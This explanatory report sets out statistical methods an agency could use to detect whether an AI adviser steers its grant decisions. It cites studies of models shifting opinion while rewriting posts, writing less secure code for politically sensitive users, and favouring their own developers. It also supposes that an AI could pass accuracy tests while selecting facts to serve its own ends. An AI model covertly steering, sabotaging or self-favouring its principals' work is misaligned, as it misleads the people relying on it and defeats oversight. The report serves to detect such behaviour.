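An agency that hasn't yet adopted an AI can make the comparison easier by starting in some offices before others. Suppose half of its regional offices receive the system in January and the other half a year later. Approvals in the early offices rise from 49% to 53%, and in the late offices from 49% to 50%. The late offices show what the budget, the minister and the better-written applications did on their own, so the agency subtracts their rise from that of the early offices:

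(53 − 49) − (50 − 49) = 3 points.

Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*. It requires that the two groups' approval rates would have moved in parallel without the AI, though the offices can differ in other ways. That is doubtful if the first offices to get the system were those with the most enthusiastic managers. The UK Government guidance therefore suggests randomising who gets access first where possible. The late offices also provide a second test, because if the AI caused the earlier rise, their approval rates should rise by a similar amount when they get the system.

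This comparison is less precise. With 5,000 applications in each half each year, the estimate of three points has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way, even if the offices differ only by chance. A real lean of three points would often go undetected.

If the whole agency starts using the AI on the same day, it might compare itself with a *synthetic control*, a mixture of other institutions weighted so that their combined past rates track the agency's own. Alternatively, the agency could use the AI only for requests above a certain sum and compare applications just above the cutoff with those just below. This gives an estimate only for grants of about that size, and applicants who know about the cutoff may adjust their requests to it. All these methods depend on a group that the AI has not yet influenced, and such groups are becoming harder to find.

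### When the AI has already influenced the baseline

*Contamination* happens when the AI influences the people or records that were meant to serve as the baseline. Kobak and colleagues could not distinguish abstracts edited by a model from abstracts whose authors had picked up the model's vocabulary, although they expected the second effect to be much smaller and slower. People do seem to pick up this vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) analysed more than a million hours of recorded speech and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "meticulous" and "boast", abruptly became more common in spontaneous talk after its release.

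Other people avoid those words because they now sound like a chatbot. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which reaction is stronger, and that projecting human vocabulary forward from 2022 becomes less reliable every year. The influence can therefore distort a baseline in either direction.

An officer at the grants agency who has read a thousand AI summaries has probably absorbed some of their idea of a good project. If she then decides a file without the AI, she may still look for the strengths it usually praises. Suppose officers have absorbed a third of the system's three-point lean. Working alone, they now approve 51% of applications instead of 50%, and the agency measures

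53 − 51 = 2 points.

If they had absorbed all of it, the agency would measure no steering. If they had come to resent the system and rejected whatever sounded like it, the agency would overestimate the steering.

Records become contaminated in more mundane ways. New officers learn the job from cases that others decided with the AI last year. The archive the AI searches for precedents fills up with decisions it helped to make. Even records from before the official launch may reflect AI use, because staff often use chatbots before anyone approves them. The agency might have to drop the year before the launch from the comparison, as Kobak and colleagues dropped 2023.

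This is why an agency should collect its baseline before adoption. Under the UK Government guidance, evaluators should document precisely what business as usual consists of before the AI is introduced. Because an approval rate isn't enough for that, the agency should keep the complete applications, including refused ones, and the officers' reasons, the criteria and the budget at the time. It could also have two officers independently decide a sample of files without AI to learn how often they disagree. The agency can't recreate this material later with officers who have spent two years reading AI summaries.

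Even a well-kept baseline becomes less useful as conditions change. Decisions from 2022 are largely free of AI influence, but they concern that year's applications and budgets. Recent decisions fit present conditions better but are more likely to have been influenced by AI. An agency can use both as baselines and see whether the results agree, but it has no general rule for what to believe when they don't.

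### Judging decisions by their results

An agency might prefer to judge its decisions by their outcomes instead of comparing them with past decisions, but it sees results only for projects it funded. If projects funded on the AI's advice do well, the steering could be an improvement. The agency can see whether the library's evening classes fill up, but a project it refused may never take place. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a decision system come from the system itself.

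Suppose 4,180 of this year's 5,300 funded projects succeed. The agency still doesn't know how many of its 4,700 refusals were right. The share of its decisions that were correct could be anywhere from 42%, if every refused project would have succeeded, to 89%, if every one would have failed.

Some of the missing results exist, because a refused applicant may find other money and run the project anyway. The agency could follow up on such projects. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes these hidden outcomes from those that never come about because the decision was no. It also notes that acceptance rates don't depend on outcomes. The agency can therefore study whether the AI changed its approvals without solving the selective labels problem, but it has to deal with that problem to learn whether the approvals got better.

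Banks have long faced the same difficulty with loans they refused. One of their remedies is *reject inference*, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions of it, including extrapolation from accepted applicants. These estimates can be wrong when decision-makers knew something they didn't record. For example, an officer may have refused a sports club after phoning and learning that its treasurer had just resigned. On paper the club looks like clubs that got money and did well, so the estimate will be too favourable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that such unrecorded information generally leaves a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, one must also assume that accepted and refused cases with the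 same recorded facts would have turned out alike on average.

Results can also shift because people respond to the AI. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a setting in which people change in response to the model a decision-maker adopts, and the decision-maker then observes outcomes only for those it accepts. A higher success rate at the grants agency could mean that the AI picks better projects or that it has attracted safer ones.

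Ben-Michael and colleagues found a partial solution. A randomised trial can estimate the difference between the error rates of deciding with and without the AI, even though neither rate is known. Suppose the agency randomly divides its 10,000 applications in half and uses the AI for only one half. A mistake is either funding a project that fails or refusing one that would have succeeded. Let G be the unknown number of projects in each half that would succeed if funded. Because the split is random, G is the same in both halves, apart from chance.

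| | Funded projects that succeed | Funded projects that fail | Refused projects that would have succeeded | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 2,090 | 560 | G − 2,090 | G − 1,530 |
| Without the AI | 2,000 | 500 | G − 2,000 | G − 1,500 |

The half with the AI contained 30 fewer mistakes, whatever G is. In that half, the agency funded 150 more projects, of which 90 succeeded and 60 failed. But the share of funded projects that succeeded was slightly lower with the AI, at 78.9% instead of 80%, so an agency that watched only its success rate would have concluded that the AI was doing harm.

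The calculation counts a wasted grant and a missed opportunity as equally bad. The agency can weight them differently and G will still cancel out. But the verdict may change, so the agency needs to choose the weights first. The method also requires that the AI affect projects only through the officers' decisions. The comparison would fail if applicants learned that an AI had backed them and put in more or less effort as a result.

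### Testing the adviser against the decision-maker

Most institutions have never randomised anything, but they do have a record of what the adviser recommended, what the decision-maker chose and how the choice turned out. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an outside observer could use such a record to tell whether the adviser or the decision-maker is better informed. His main example is a government and its opposition. He considers comparing a government with other countries or with its own past, but notes that people can dispute which country or period is comparable.

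In his model, either the decision-maker or the adviser knows everything the other knows and more. The observer uses a *scoring test*, which gives each round a number based on the choice, the advice and the result, then averages the numbers. Both parties care only about winning the test. When they choose at the same time, some scoring test identifies the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the score is the value of the chosen option if the adviser named the same one, and minus that value if the adviser named the other. The decision-maker wins if the average is zero or higher.

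Suppose option A is worth 3 and option B is worth 1. A decision-maker who knows this can choose A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. If the adviser names A, the average score is

¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0,

and if the adviser names B, it is −¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1, which is also 0. She can hold the score at zero whatever the adviser does. To find those odds she has to know what the options are worth. If the adviser knows more about their values than she does, she will sometimes get the odds wrong, and the adviser can exploit this to push the average below zero.

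But she now chooses the worse option three quarters of the time, and gets an average value of 1.5 when she could have had 3. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test that reliably identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half the value of good decisions, which is no better than tossing a coin.

At the grants agency, the AI recommends first and the officer reacts. Babichenko proves that when one party reacts to the other, no scoring test works in general. One exception roughly fits grants. If refusal has a known value, such as the money saved, and only approval is risky, a scoring test can work as long as the adviser goes first. The test counts only funded projects. The AI loses points when a project it recommended turns out worse than keeping the money, or when one it advised against turns out better, and gains points in the opposite cases. If the officer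 went first, no scoring test would work, because the AI could never prove that a project she had refused would have succeeded.

To win this test, an officer would have to fund projects she could see were bad when the AI recommended them, so that the failures went on record, and refuse good ones it recommended, so that it got no credit. We would hope that a real officer funds the projects she thinks best, but then the test no longer works. Babichenko gives an example in which both parties honestly choose what they think best, and the record looks exactly the same whether the adviser or the decision-maker knows more.

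He also describes ways around these results. An institution could run the test only in rare rounds and reward good decisions in all the others, which makes the loss negligible in the long run, at least when the two parties choose simultaneously. More practically, it could ask both parties to forecast the result of the chosen option and then compare their errors. For example, the grants officer and the AI could each estimate a funded project's chance of success.

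These tests compare how much each party knows, so they can't show whether the AI is loyal to the agency. Babichenko's model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good result and differs only in what they know. A well-informed AI could win every such test while steering the agency toward the AI's own ends. For example, it might forecast the library's enrollment perfectly and still choose which facts to put in the summary to serve those ends.

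### Putting limits on the steering

The agency's records have now supplied four baselines, each with something to be said for it:

| Baseline | Approval rate | Implied steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three years before the AI | 48% | +5 points |
| Last year before the AI | 49% | +4 points |
| Trend of the three years, continued | 50% | +3 points |
| Old approval rates applied to this year's better-written applications | 56% | −3 points |

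The agency can assume that the true baseline lies between the lowest and the highest instead of picking one. The steering then lies between 53 − 56 = −3 points and 53 − 48 = +5 points. Statisticians call this *partial identification* because the data and a stated assumption narrow a quantity to a range instead of a single value. Nothing in the calculation makes the middle of the range, +1, more likely than −2 or +4, so it is not a best estimate.

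The narrow range of −3 to +5 points depends on the assumption that the four baselines aren't all too high or all too low. An unexpected budget cut, for example, could have pushed the true baseline below 48%. Without that assumption, the agency's records alone allow a range of −47 to +53 points. Knowing that 3,500 applications were clear cases, half of them approvals and half refusals, would narrow that only to between −29.5 and +35.5 points.

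The range still includes zero, and the direction of the steering depends on how many well-written applications officers would approve without the AI. The 56% baseline assumes they would still approve 60%. If they would approve fewer than about 56%, and still 40% of the remaining applications, the baseline would fall below 53% and the steering would be upward. To find out, the agency needs officers to decide some of this year's well-written applications without the AI.

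## Comparing the recommendations of several models

Having officers decide cases without the AI takes staff time. An agency can use less of it by giving this year's applications to several other AI models and checking whether they recommend the same decisions as its own model. All the models are given the same files, so a new budget, a new minister or better-written applications can't explain a difference between their recommendations. But the comparison won't reveal any bias that all the models share.

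### Running the comparison

The agency first draws a random sample of the year's applications, say 2,000 of 10,000, including ones it refused. It then gives each model the same documents, criteria and question, without showing it the other models' answers or the agency's decision.

Giving every model the same documents hides any steering that comes from the choice of documents. If the agency's system left the note about the late accounts out of the ten documents it chose about the library, every model will miss it. The agency should therefore run a second round in which each model searches the archive itself. One round should also leave out the contractor's standing instructions, such as "prefer projects that can start this year", because they may sway every model that receives them.

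The models should come from different developers, and at least one should be an older version that no one can update. The agency can store an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its internal parameters) on its own computers, whereas a rented model may change or disappear. If the agency can keep the version it first adopted, it can also measure the effect of later updates. For example, if that version recommends approving 51% of the sample and the current version recommends approving 53% of the same applications, the updates account for the two-point difference, apart from chance.

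Chance matters because language models choose their words partly at random, and the same model can recommend a grant in one run and a refusal in the next. Running each model several times on each file shows how often this happens. Suppose single runs of models A and B disagree on 10% of files, while two runs of the same model disagree on 6%. The stable difference between the models is then

10% − 6% = 4%.

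Any two models, A and B, can be compared by taking the rate at which they disagree with each other and subtracting the average rate at which two runs of the same model disagree. If A recommends approving a certain file with probability p and B with probability q, they disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same model disagree with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over A and B. The difference is (p − q)², which is zero if the models have the same probability of recommending approval. In the simplest case, a stable difference of 4% across all files means that A and B reliably give opposite answers on 4% of them. If A alone recommends approval on 3% of files and B alone on 1%, A's approval rate is two percentage points higher.

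With one run per model on the same 2,000 files, that two-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The margin would be 3.1 points if the models had read different files. Running each model five times on the same files reduces the margin to 1.0 points, but further runs would never bring it below about 0.9. After the first few runs, the agency should therefore spend its money on more files.

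Running each model five times also helps to find the applications on which the models reliably disagree. If both models recommended approval at random half the time, a split of five approvals to none would occur in only about one in 500 applications. A split of three to two could easily happen by chance, so it is little evidence of a real disagreement.

The agency then gives each file with a stable disagreement, about 80 here, to two reviewers, who should judge it separately and without knowing which model wrote which recommendation. Because they judge one case at a time, they will catch errors more easily than a lean across many cases. They should also review some files on which all the models agreed, because a bias shared by all the models would not cause disagreements.

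### What the comparison cannot measure

Suppose for simplicity that officers follow every recommendation. A model's approval rate is then the sum of three parts:

approval rate = baseline + shared lean + own lean.

A *shared lean* is a bias that several AI models have in common, so comparing them with each other does not reveal it. A model's *own lean* is how far it differs from the group's average, so the own leans average zero. Model A below is the system the agency uses.

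| Model | Baseline | Shared lean | Own lean | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +2 | +1 | 53% |
| B | 50% | +2 | −1 | 51% |
| C | 50% | +2 | 0 | 52% |

The agency sees only the last column. When it subtracts B's rate from A's, the baseline and the shared lean cancel:

(50 + 2 + 1) − (50 + 2 − 1) = 2 points.

The comparison shows the two-point spread between A and B but not the two points that all three models have in common. Model A steers the agency's decisions by three points, but it is only one point above the group's average of 52%.

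Adding more models wouldn't separate the baseline from the lean, just as adding more of the agency's own records wouldn't. A baseline of 55% with a shared lean of −3 would produce the same three rates, and then even A, which looks like the most generous model, would be making the agency stricter.

### Six models reading the same policies

A Harvard-led team found that models differ in how they assess government documents. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same 31-item checklist, grouped into five dimensions: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The models scored each item from 0, if a policy didn't address it, to 100, if it was central and enforceable. Weighted averages of these scores give each model's estimate of how much a policy focuses on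 each dimension.

The team also built its own scorer, using software that turns passages of text into lists of numbers and measures how close the passages are in meaning. They developed and tested it on 91 "model policies", which were laws, orders and proposals, each typical of its field. They also interviewed 24 specialists about the checklist.

The paper gives all six models' scores for five of these policies. The models agreed on the main dimension every time but differed on the secondary ones. The table shows two examples, the AI provisions of the 2026 US defence authorisation act and the EU's Digital Markets Act. It also shows how many of each model's 25 scores were zero.

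| Model | Safety and security score, defence act | Civil and human rights score, Digital Markets Act | Zeros out of 25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 29 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 54 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19 | 60 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 55 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44 | 45 | 3 |

An official who asked Grok about the defence act would hear much less about safety than one who asked Gemini. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), the team's article on the study, adds that Grok put more than 70% of its weight on a single dimension per policy. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy. The article also lists Kimi, Grok and DeepSeek as models that often give zeros, but Kimi gave the fewest in the five published examples.

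The team then analyzed 883 further US governance documents. According to the article, the pattern held there too, which shows that the difference is systematic rather than an effect of wording or chance. The paper supports a narrower claim. For these documents, it compares only GPT-5.2 and Kimi with the team's scorer, and only on which dimension came first in each document. The three produced broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, and differed mainly on whether a document was about safety or national security. The paper describes a single prompt and no repeated runs, so some of the differences between models could be run-to-run variation.

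Carvão and colleagues say that their study does not prove where the differences come from. They suspect that training data, later tuning, product design, hidden instructions and run-to-run variation all contribute. They also don't claim that each model has a permanent worldview, since an update can change its behaviour. They advise agencies to record the model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked it.

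The team's scorer isn't a neutral standard either. It gave the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, 41 points for antitrust and nearly as many for national security. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of software tends to push scores toward the middle. All six models gave Colorado's AI law a zero for antitrust, while the scorer gave it 54. The models may all have missed the law's antitrust content, or the scorer may have greatly overstated it.

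### Nine models that lean the same way

To measure a shared lean, researchers need a baseline that doesn't come from another model. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, used social media posts written by people and already labeled as for or against a topic. They asked nine models from five families to improve the posts while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. They worded the request three ways and collected five answers to each version. Automatic classifiers then judged whether each rewritten post was for or against the topic.

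For feminism, the researchers used 200 posts in favour and 200 against, so 50% were in favour before rewriting. All nine models changed many more posts from against to in favour than the reverse. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the share in favour after rewriting.

| Model | Posts against that became in favour | Posts in favour that became against | Share in favour afterwards |
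|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4% | 1.2% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.0% | 0.3% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 1.2% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7% | 1.2% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.7% | 1.1% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 1.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8% | 0.9% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% | 4.0% | 56% |

The last column averages about 70%, so the shared lean is about 20 points, and the models' own leans range from about −13 to +10. Someone who saw only the rewritten posts would have to guess the baseline from figures between 56% and 80%. They might well suspect gpt-oss-20b of a bias against feminism, although it changed the balance of opinion least.

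In a related task, the models wrote posts from people's arguments, and all nine shifted the opinions expressed toward gun control and against the death penalty. They reversed between 11% and 23% of the arguments for the death penalty, but at most about 2% of those against it. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, which announced the findings after the team presented them in July 2026, also emphasises that different models nudged posts in similar directions.

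Comparing the models would have revealed that they leaned in different directions on some topics. Eight of them reversed more posts in favour of atheism than posts against it, while GPT-5.6 Luna did the opposite. The models also split on school uniforms and Donald Trump.

Most people wouldn't publish a post that reversed their opinion, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversals out of their main analysis. They still found a lean in most combinations of model and topic, because the models also made posts more or less emphatic without changing sides. The study's classifiers are a weaker point, since they judged only about 82% of the human posts on feminism correctly and may mistake polished, upbeat prose for support. When the researchers added political viewpoints to one model's instructions, the scores moved in the expected directions, which suggests the classifiers measure opinion. The researchers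 still recommend repeating the work with human participants.

Eight of the nine models are open-weight, and most of those are fairly small. The task, improving a post about feminism, is closer to summarising an application than to recommending a grant, because a summary also has to reword somebody else's text without changing its meaning. Even so, the size of the lean could be very different in summaries of applications.

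An agency couldn't have predicted these leans reliably by asking the models for their opinions. A model's stated opinion on a topic was only moderately correlated with the direction in which it pushed people's posts (r = 0.41). For example, the models expressed positive opinions of atheism but tended to push posts against it. The comparison should therefore use real cases instead of a questionnaire.

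### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that models tend to make on the same cases and in the same direction. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured them on multiple-choice tests, which have known right answers. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

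Not all of this excess is bias. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them too. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will appear to make the same error.

A third experiment is closer to the agency's work. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. When one model rated a candidate higher than the researchers did, the other usually did too.

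Errors in the human ratings inflate the 0.65 correlation, because when a person judges a résumé too harshly, both models look too generous. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' and all the errors were independent, the correlation would still be 0.5. The 0.65 is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared bias than it first appears.

### Where a shared lean could come from

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that one reason for the similar leans they found is that developers train their models on much of the same internet text. If successful grant applications on the web are mostly polished and enthusiastic, models from several companies could learn to associate enthusiasm with merit.

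A developer may also train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called *distillation*, and the new model can pick up the old one's preferences along with its skills. This can happen unintentionally too, because a growing share of internet text comes from language models.

If human raters at several companies reward a helpful, positive tone, those companies' models may all tend to avoid discouraging anyone. In the Oxford experiment, Qwen3 32B received a post asking whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, and rewrote it as praise for experienced leadership. The model may have favoured the candidate, or it may have had trouble making a contemptuous post sound engaging. Either tendency could raise the approval rate at the grants agency.

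The agency can also make every model lean the same way by giving them all the same instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature of the social network X that asks the Grok model to explain a post, and tried it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations backed the writer's position 24 percentage points more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer statistically significant. A comparison in which every model received that guideline could have hidden its effect.

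These causes probably overlap. The guideline is the only one that the researchers isolated by experiment, and its effect on other models may differ.

### Whether different or older models would help

Choosing models from different developers does less to avoid a shared lean than one would expect. Across 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on errors by only about two percentage points, after allowing for their accuracy. Accuracy made much more difference. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. The models that an agency would most want to consult are therefore likely to make the most similar errors. This may partly reflect flawed test questions, which would account for a larger share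 of a strong model's errors.

Models with different brand names may not be independent. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked the applicants at random, 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When every employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap shows how similarly the models ranked people but doesn't show how unfair the rankings were.

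Comparing models from different countries could still expose ideological leanings. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite research by Buyl and others, who found that models tend to reflect the ideology prevalent where their developers are based. For the grants agency, the comparison would help only if the leaning in question varied between countries, and a preference for polished prose might not vary that way.

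A frozen older model gives a fixed baseline for measuring change, and it learned from an internet with less AI-written text. But it can also be biased, sometimes more than newer models. In the feminism test, Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, produced 70% of posts in favour, and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna produced 59%. With Llama as the baseline, Luna would appear to push opinion 11 points against feminism, even though both models had pushed opinion towards it.

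### Disagreement can come from ability

Suppose an older model recommends rejecting the library's application because it can't find proof of matching funds, and a newer one finds the letter on page 47 of the file. If this happens often, the newer model will recommend approving more applications because it finds evidence the older one misses. An evaluator who used the older model as the baseline would mistake that improvement for steering.

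Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself answered incorrectly. An agency that asks a third model to settle disagreements should expect the same problem, so people should review those disagreements.

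The agency can also ask each model factual questions about the files, such as how many months late the library filed its accounts. If one model often gets the facts wrong in cases where the two disagree, a difference in ability probably explains much of the disagreement. If both answer correctly and still make different recommendations, they may be giving the facts different weight. The agency would need further tests to tell which explanation is right.

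### Why the majority is not neutral

The majority recommendation of several models can be a poor baseline. In the Oxford data, even the average of nine models was 20 points from the original balance of opinion. Voting can also increase a lean that the models share.

Take three models that each have a shared lean of two points and no lean of their own, so each would approve 5,200 of the 10,000 applications. In the simplified agency, with its 1,750 clear approvals and 6,500 toss-ups, each model then approves 3,450 of the toss-ups, or 53.1%. If the three models decide the toss-ups independently of each other, at least two of them approve a given one with probability

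3 × 0.531² − 2 × 0.531³ ≈ 0.546.

The majority therefore approves about 3,550 toss-ups and 5,300 applications in total. The majority vote leans by three points, compared with two for each model, because combining the votes removes some of the randomness but keeps the lean the models share. With nine such models, the majority would approve about 5,490 applications. If the models gave identical answers on every file, the majority would approve 5,200, the same number as each model alone.

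## Changing one fact in a case and asking the same model again

An agency can test its model by taking a real application, changing one fact that should not affect the decision, and running the model again. If the recommendations shift consistently in one direction across applications, the changed fact is influencing them. The test doesn't rely on comparisons with other models, which may share the same bias.

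Unlike an officer, a model can reread the library's file with no memory of the first reading, as long as the agency starts a new session and turns off any memory feature. The agency can therefore get one recommendation for the library's actual application and another for the same application with one fact changed, such as the library's partner. No other method lets the agency produce a counterfactual whenever it wants one. But this counterfactual shows only what the same AI would have advised about a slightly different application, not what officers would have decided without AI.

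A *matched-case test* gives a model two versions of a case that differ only in a fact that should not matter. The method comes from field experiments on hiring discrimination. In a well-known 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, randomly giving each a name more common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back the applicants with white-sounding names more often. The economists couldn't send an employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they had to average over different résumés and many employers. Researchers can give the same model both versions of a case. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes how other researchers have since repeated the experiment on language models, varying the applicant's race, gender or political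 affiliation.

### Testing the grants agency's AI

Suppose the agency suspects that its AI favours applicants with links to the vendor that developed it. To test this, the auditor has to choose another company to compare with the vendor. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models recommended skin care products from lists of ten with the same price, rating and description. One brand in each list was real and nine were invented. Equal treatment would have given each product about 10% of the recommendations, but the models never recommended an invented brand. If the auditor compared the vendor with an invented company, the test might therefore mostly measure whether the AI favours well-known companies.

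Prestige can cause the same confusion. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding an affiliation such as Google DeepMind, MIT or a Nobel laureate's lab reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations by as much as 32.5%. Google develops Gemini, but this result can't show whether the model favoured its own developer or famous institutions in general. The auditor should compare the vendor with a technology company of similar size and reputation.

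The auditor then draws 1,000 of the year's applications and creates versions of each that differ only in an added sentence about a company that will lend the project laptops. One version names the vendor and another names company B. The model version and its standing instructions also stay the same. Each version should go through the whole system, with the AI retrieving documents and writing a summary afresh, because favouritism could enter at either step.

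A third version names company C, which is also comparable. Replacing B with C should make no difference, so this comparison serves as a check on the test itself. The results might look like this:

| Partners compared | Approval with both | Approval only with the first | Approval only with the second | Refusal with both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and company B | 505 | 45 | 15 | 435 | +3.0 points |
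| Company C and company B | 490 | 29 | 30 | 451 | −0.1 points |

The first difference is (45 − 15) / 1,000, or three percentage points in the vendor's favour. About 60 recommendations changed in each comparison, which is no more than the model's randomness would produce if two runs on an identical file disagree 6% of the time. The evidence that the name matters is therefore the direction of the changes. If the vendor's name had no effect, each changed recommendation would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur about once in 7,400 tests.

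As in the comparison of several models, using the same files on both sides narrows the margin of error, here to

1.96 × √(45 + 15 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.5 points.

With 1,000 different files for each version, the margin would have been 4.4 points, and the three-point difference could easily have been chance.

The three-percentage-point increase applies only to applicants who mention the vendor. If 400 of the year's 10,000 applicants do, that produces about 12 extra recommendations for approval. The agency would have good evidence of favouritism that it should correct, but it could explain only a small part of the 300 additional grants.

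### Tibet and the security of computer code

A lean may also affect the quality of a model's work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the model's instructions saying who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for 30,250 requests in total. Another language model then rated the security of the code.

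The model's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time without any added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this difference of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50% relative to the original 19%. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

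The Tibet comparison isn't closely matched, because the baseline instructions mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Comparing Tibet with another location for the same system would have isolated the effect of the political detail. The samples are also fairly small. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, the difference has a margin of error of about seven points either way. With 121 combinations, a few differences that large could arise by chance. But the result is harder to dismiss as chance because several of the phrases that had an effect concern subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

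A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 answers by hand to check the model that rated the code, and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from alarming findings, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese rules may have unintentionally given it negative associations with certain groups.

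DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. A customer would notice a refusal, but someone who received a working program with a security flaw would have no reason to connect the flaw to the word "Tibet".

### Whether models favour their own developers

Matched cases are harder to construct from real events because a model may know which company was involved. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, got around this by collecting 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and using 25 different prompts to ask 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Judge models rated how favourable each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5.

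A company's models might discuss a story about it favourably because the story isn't very damaging. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for how favourably all the models discussed each story and for how favourable each model was in general. The remaining favouritism towards a model's own developer, on a scale where 1 is complete favouritism, was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The xAI result corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point rating scale and the OpenAI result to about 0.14, which nobody would notice in a single answer.

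Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. However, their method would not detect leniency that all the models show toward every AI company. The experiment also concerns how models discuss bad publicity, and a model that defends its developer may still treat the developer's customers fairly.

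*The Quiet Bundling*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, describes a test closer to institutional decisions. It used two coding agents (AI systems that write software with little supervision), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent rated pieces of code that researchers had randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex or a human, or left without an author. Neither agent rated code meaningfully higher when it was attributed to its own developer's model, so an auditor who ran only this test would have cleared both.

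But the agents did favour their developers when choosing which company's AI a new program should use. Claude Code chose Anthropic more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI almost every time. The researchers then changed a fact that *should* matter by describing the rival's product as faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched to the rival, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic 88% of the time.

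The same Claude model chose Anthropic only 22% of the time when it ran outside Claude Code, without the agent's built-in instructions and tools. That fell to 16% when the researchers described the rival as better. Free Systems concludes that the preference came mainly from the software around the model. The grants agency should therefore test the complete system its officers use, including the contractor's instructions, because testing the model alone could miss most of the lean.

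### Whether models favour text written by AI

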